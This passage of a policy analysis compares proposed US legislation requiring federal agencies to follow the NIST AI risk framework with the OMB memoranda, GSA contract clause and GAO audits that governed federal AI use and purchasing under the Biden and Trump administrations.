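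The House Science Committee made a similar choice in June 2026, six weeks after it received H.R. 8819. It advanced several AI bills that would direct NIST to develop explicitly voluntary guidelines or resources, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The committee reported that one of these, on documenting AI models, passed 35–0. Another would have NIST support research and standards for tracing the origin of digital content. This overlaps with the labeling standards in H.R. 8819, so Lieu would lose one argument for his bill if the other became law.

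Lack of money may also have been an obstacle in 2026. At the same markup, Obernolte argued that $20 million a year was too little for the responsibilities of NIST's AI center. He offered an amendment to raise the amount to $100 million, then withdrew it. Congress had provided at most $10 million for fiscal 2026. H.R. 8819 would have NIST write and update a large new set of standards but provide no funds for the work. Members who already thought NIST's AI work was underfunded had some reason to settle its funding before adding to that work.

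Committee approval would not have been enough. Neither S. 3312 nor the PREPARED for AI Act became law, despite their better-placed sponsors. The defense bill probably remained the measure's best chance. The House's fiscal 2027 version of that bill also takes a voluntary approach to AI, with an amendment, adopted by voice vote, that directs the Pentagon to issue voluntary guidance for AI contractors on espionage and insider threats. Nunn, the Republican cosponsor of H.R. 8819, got eight amendments into the same bill, on subjects including Taiwan, blockchain and Air National Guard bases, but none on the NIST framework.

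## How much of the bill did presidents put into effect without it?

Under Presidents Biden and Trump, OMB imposed risk management rules on the federal AI uses most likely to affect people's rights or safety, but no president has ordered agencies to follow the NIST framework as a whole. The rules leave out most of the AI the Warner–Moran bill would have covered but are stricter than the bill on the uses they include. They have never required suppliers to attest to NIST's standards.

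### Biden's order

President Biden signed *Executive Order 14110* on October 30, 2023, three days before Moran introduced the bill. He gave OMB 150 days to tell agencies which practices they must follow when their AI affects people's rights or safety. He listed six practices for OMB to include where appropriate, such as assessing data quality, monitoring systems in use and letting people contest decisions. The order described these as "derived from" the NIST framework and the *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, a 2022 White House document, but it did not tell agencies to apply the framework itself.

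NIST had 270 days to write a companion to the framework, covering generative AI, which produces text, images and other content. After OMB issued its guidance, NIST had 90 days to develop guidelines and tools to support the required practices. These guidelines would have resembled those in the bill, except that agencies would not have had to follow them.

OMB issued its guidance on March 28, 2024, the last day allowed. The president's order seems to have prompted OMB to act faster than the AI in Government Act had, though AI had also become a much more pressing subject by then.

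### The 2024 memoranda

OMB's *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), or M-24-10, covered AI whose output was a principal basis for a decision or action affecting rights or safety, so it would not normally have covered a spam filter. Agencies had until December 1, 2024, to apply minimum practices to covered AI or stop using it.

Nine practices applied to all such AI. Before using a system, an agency had to assess its likely impact, test it in realistic conditions and have the results reviewed by officials who had not helped develop it. The agency then had to monitor the system, review it at least once a year and train the staff who operated it. Six more practices applied to AI that affected people's rights.

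The bill would have let the agency buy the fraud-detection tool from the earlier example, which wrongly flags older people's claims twice as often as other claims. Under M-24-10, if the flags were a principal basis for decisions, the agency would have had to look for such disparities and reduce any that led to unlawful discrimination or harmful bias. If it could not adequately reduce the risk of unlawful discrimination, it would have had to stop using the tool for decisions. It would also have had to notify claimants when the tool led to a decision against them and, where practicable, offer a human review.

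These practices had several exceptions. Each agency had to appoint a chief AI officer, who could waive a practice for a particular system if following it would increase overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer had to report the waiver to OMB within 30 days, and the agency generally had to publish a summary. OMB could also extend the deadline by up to a year. The practices did not bind intelligence agencies, and the memorandum excluded national security systems. OMB (2024) told commenters that including those systems would be inappropriate because Biden's order reserved them for a separate memorandum.

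M-24-10 only "encouraged" agencies to draw on the NIST framework for risks that the minimum practices did not address. *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (2025), a law journal article, describes such memoranda as "intermediate instruments," which turn broad principles into structures and procedures. OMB settled some questions that NIST left open, including when an agency must stop using a system.

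The purchasing memorandum was OMB's *Advancing the Responsible Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2024), or M-24-18. It is dated September 24, 2024, OMB's deadline under Biden's order, but OMB released it on October 3, according to the White House's *OMB Issues Guidance to Advance the Responsible Acquisition of AI in Government* (2024). Agencies then had about four weeks to identify their contracts for AI that affected rights or safety, and another month to make those contracts comply with the memorandum.

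Under those contracts, suppliers had to give agencies the information they needed to carry out the M-24-10 practices. They also had to allow enough access and time for realistic testing, or provide detailed results of their own tests. This requirement was close to the access term in the bill, although a supplier could comply without revealing its model's parameters. As far as practicable, suppliers also had to report serious incidents within 72 hours, or within a period suited to their severity.

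M-24-18 cited the NIST framework only as a source of "more specific advice and best practices." OMB planned to consult the FAR Council and others on whether agencies needed further rules. The memorandum's terms for other AI contracts applied to solicitations from March 23, 2025, and OMB issued a replacement 11 days later.

### What the Trump administration kept

President Trump rescinded Biden's order in January 2025, according to GAO. In a second order that month, reproduced by CounselStack, he told officials to review everything the government had done under Biden's. On April 3, OMB issued new memoranda on using and buying AI. In the White House (2025) announcement, Greg Barbaccia of the Office of the Federal Chief Information Officer largely blamed "unnecessary bureaucracy and outdated procurement processes" for agencies' slow adoption of AI.

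The new memorandum on use kept more of the Biden rules than that criticism might suggest. OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), or M-25-21, merged the two categories of risky AI into one, called "high-impact." Agencies must follow seven practices for it:

- test the system before using it
- complete an impact assessment, including an independent review within the agency
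- monitor the system's performance and any harmful effects
- train the people who operate it
- provide suitable human oversight
- offer human review and appeals, where appropriate
- let users and the public give feedback, where appropriate

Agencies had until April 3, 2026, 16 months after the original deadline in M-24-10, to document that they followed these practices. They must stop using any high-impact system that does not comply, unless they have a waiver. The grounds for waivers are the same as before, but small, short pilot programs are now exempt if the chief AI officer approves them.

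OMB presumes that AI is high-impact if it is a principal basis for detecting fraud against government services, so the benefits agency would still have to test its tool and consider the effects on claimants' civil rights. But under M-25-21, OMB no longer explicitly requires the agency to compare error rates across demographic groups, or to notify people when AI leads to a decision against them. Claimants can appeal a denial, but they will find it harder to challenge the software if they don't know the agency used it.

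Agencies can also more easily decide that a system presumed to be high-impact does not meet the definition. In 2024, only the chief AI officer could make that decision, after a documented risk assessment, and had to report it to OMB within 30 days. Now another official can make it if they notify the chief AI officer in writing, and the agency reports it to OMB on request. The benefits agency might argue that its decisions rest mainly on human reviewers' work and that the tool only selects claims for them to examine. It would still generally have to publish a summary of its reasons.

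M-25-21 never mentions NIST or its framework. It is still indirectly connected to the framework, because it tells agencies to follow Executive Order 13960, and NIST has said the framework incorporates that order's principles.

The second memorandum, OMB's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), or M-25-22, covers purchasing. Akin's *OMB Issues Memorandum on Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025) reports that Trump had told OMB to revise M-24-18 to fit his policy of American dominance in AI. The revision emphasizes competition, low cost and avoiding dependence on a single vendor, and requires agencies to update their policies on privacy, intellectual property and data, according to the policy database AGORA's summary, *Memo 25-22 (Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government)*.

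### New terms for language models

Since December 2025 the government has focused on large language models, the technology behind chatbots. OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), or M-26-04, carries out Trump's order that the models agencies buy be truthful and ideologically neutral. Agencies must include terms on these two principles in every new solicitation for such a model, whatever its intended use, and should add them to existing contracts where practicable.

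At a minimum, the agency must request the supplier's acceptable use policy, a summary of the model or its data, resources for users, and a way to report outputs that violate the principles. It may also ask for more, such as the results of bias tests. But OMB tells agencies to avoid, where practicable, making suppliers disclose sensitive technical data such as model weights. The bill's access term would have covered a model's parameters, which include its weights.

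The memorandum is stronger on enforcement. Agencies should make the relevant terms "material to eligibility and payment," so that they can end a contract if the supplier refuses to correct a violation. This could also help the government in a False Claims Act case, where it must show that a false statement mattered to payment. Hickok (2026) criticized the memorandum for allowing vendors to evaluate themselves and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts. The bill's attestation would also have let vendors evaluate themselves.

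Agencies had until March 11, 2026, to update their purchasing policies. The Department of Energy's *Acquisition Letter AL 2026-05*, which addresses M-26-04, is dated May 8, 2026, though the department may have changed other policies earlier. The memorandum expires in December 2027 unless OMB extends it.

The General Services Administration (GSA) has also proposed its own contract clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), first published on March 6, 2026. It covered data use, intellectual property and performance, and would have overridden suppliers' commercial terms on AI, according to Crowell & Moring's *AI for Government* (2026). GSA extended the comment period to April 3 and postponed adding the clause to its main purchasing schedule, according to GovWin's *GSA Delays Inclusion of AI Clause in Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026).

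After strong objections from industry, GSA published a narrower version of the clause on June 17. It applies only when a language model processes government data under a GSA contract, according to PilieroMazza. It also exempts trade secrets from the documentation duties (Crowell & Moring, *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback*, 2026). The clause was still a proposal as of July 20 (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*, 2026). The supplier standards that the bill left to NIST would probably have faced similar pressure from industry.

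A fraud-detection tool might not use a language model. If it doesn't, GSA's clause would not apply, and M-26-04 would apply only if the agency chose to extend it. These two measures could therefore impose more contract terms on a chatbot that helps staff draft emails than on a fraud-detection tool that delays people's benefits.

### Revising the framework

In its AI Action Plan of July 23, 2025, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from the framework. In August 2026, NIST's website still described the revision as in progress.

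NIST has meanwhile kept producing voluntary guidance. It drafted a profile on AI and cybersecurity and planned to discuss it at a workshop in January 2026. In April it released a concept note for a profile on critical infrastructure, according to NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* (2026). In July it published draft templates for public documentation of AI systems and invited input until September 16.

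The revision shows the risk in the bill's phrase "or any successor document." If the bill had been in force, a president could have changed agencies' duties by having NIST rewrite the framework, without a vote in Congress.

The changes the White House requested would probably have left most of the framework's advice on testing and monitoring intact. A later administration could go further, though the 2020 act would still require NIST to define terms such as fairness and robustness. Congress could have tied agencies to the 2023 edition, but that edition would soon have gone out of date. A better safeguard would have been to require public comment and a waiting period before any revision became binding.

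### The bill and the executive rules compared

The table sets the bill's main duties beside the closest executive measures.

| Duty in the bill | Nearest measure in 2024 | Nearest measure now | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agencies follow the NIST framework | M-24-10 encourages its use and sets minimum practices for risky AI | M-25-21 sets seven practices for high-impact AI | No duty to use the framework |
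| NIST writes guidelines and minimum requirements for profiles | Executive Order 14110 orders guidelines to support OMB's practices | Voluntary NIST profiles and drafts | No binding guidelines or minimum |
| Suppliers attest to NIST's standards | M-24-18 requires information from suppliers of risky AI | M-26-04 requires information on language models | No attestation |
| The FAR Council writes purchasing rules | OMB plans to consult the council on further rules | OMB memoranda and GSA's proposed clause | No purchasing regulation based on the framework |
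| Suppliers give access to data, models and parameters | Access for testing, or the supplier's test results | M-26-04 discourages requests for model weights | No explicit right to see parameters |
| NIST develops test methods and reviews agencies' tests | Agencies test risky AI and review the results internally | Agencies test high-impact AI and review it internally | No required outside review |
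| OMB and GSA recruit experts to help agencies | Executive Order 14110 starts a hiring drive | M-25-21 encourages agencies to recruit and train | No help on request under M-25-21 |
| OMB reports to Congress on use of the framework | Public inventories, compliance plans and waiver summaries | Public inventories, compliance plans and waiver summaries | No report on use of the framework |

### What auditors have found

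Federal agencies reportedly more than doubled their use of AI from 2023 to 2024, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (April 2026). For that audit, GAO interviewed officials at GSA and the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security, Veterans Affairs and Commerce. Officials at all five said that access to technical experts was a challenge. Narayanan had made a similar point when he endorsed the bill in 2023, and the bill's expertise initiative was meant to help.

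M-25-22 also directs agencies to use a repository run by GSA to share what they learn from buying AI. GAO found that four of the five agencies, all except Commerce, were not prepared to do so, according to Nextgov's *Agencies are missing a step to share information on better AI acquisition* (2026). The four had no processes or requirements for systematically collecting these lessons, although OMB had told agencies to align their policies with the memorandum by December 29, 2025.

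The result is not encouraging, because sharing lessons is a smaller duty than testing a high-impact system. But the audit could not measure whether agencies were complying with the high-impact practices, including testing, because the deadline for them fell in the month GAO published its report.

GAO also found gaps in OMB's guidance on privacy, one of Moran's main concerns. In March 2026, it reported that a panel of experts had warned, among other things, that AI can reveal sensitive personal information in raw data. GAO recommended that OMB specify the known privacy risks agencies should consider when writing their AI policies, and give more advice on auditing models and separating out sensitive data, according to ExecutiveGov.
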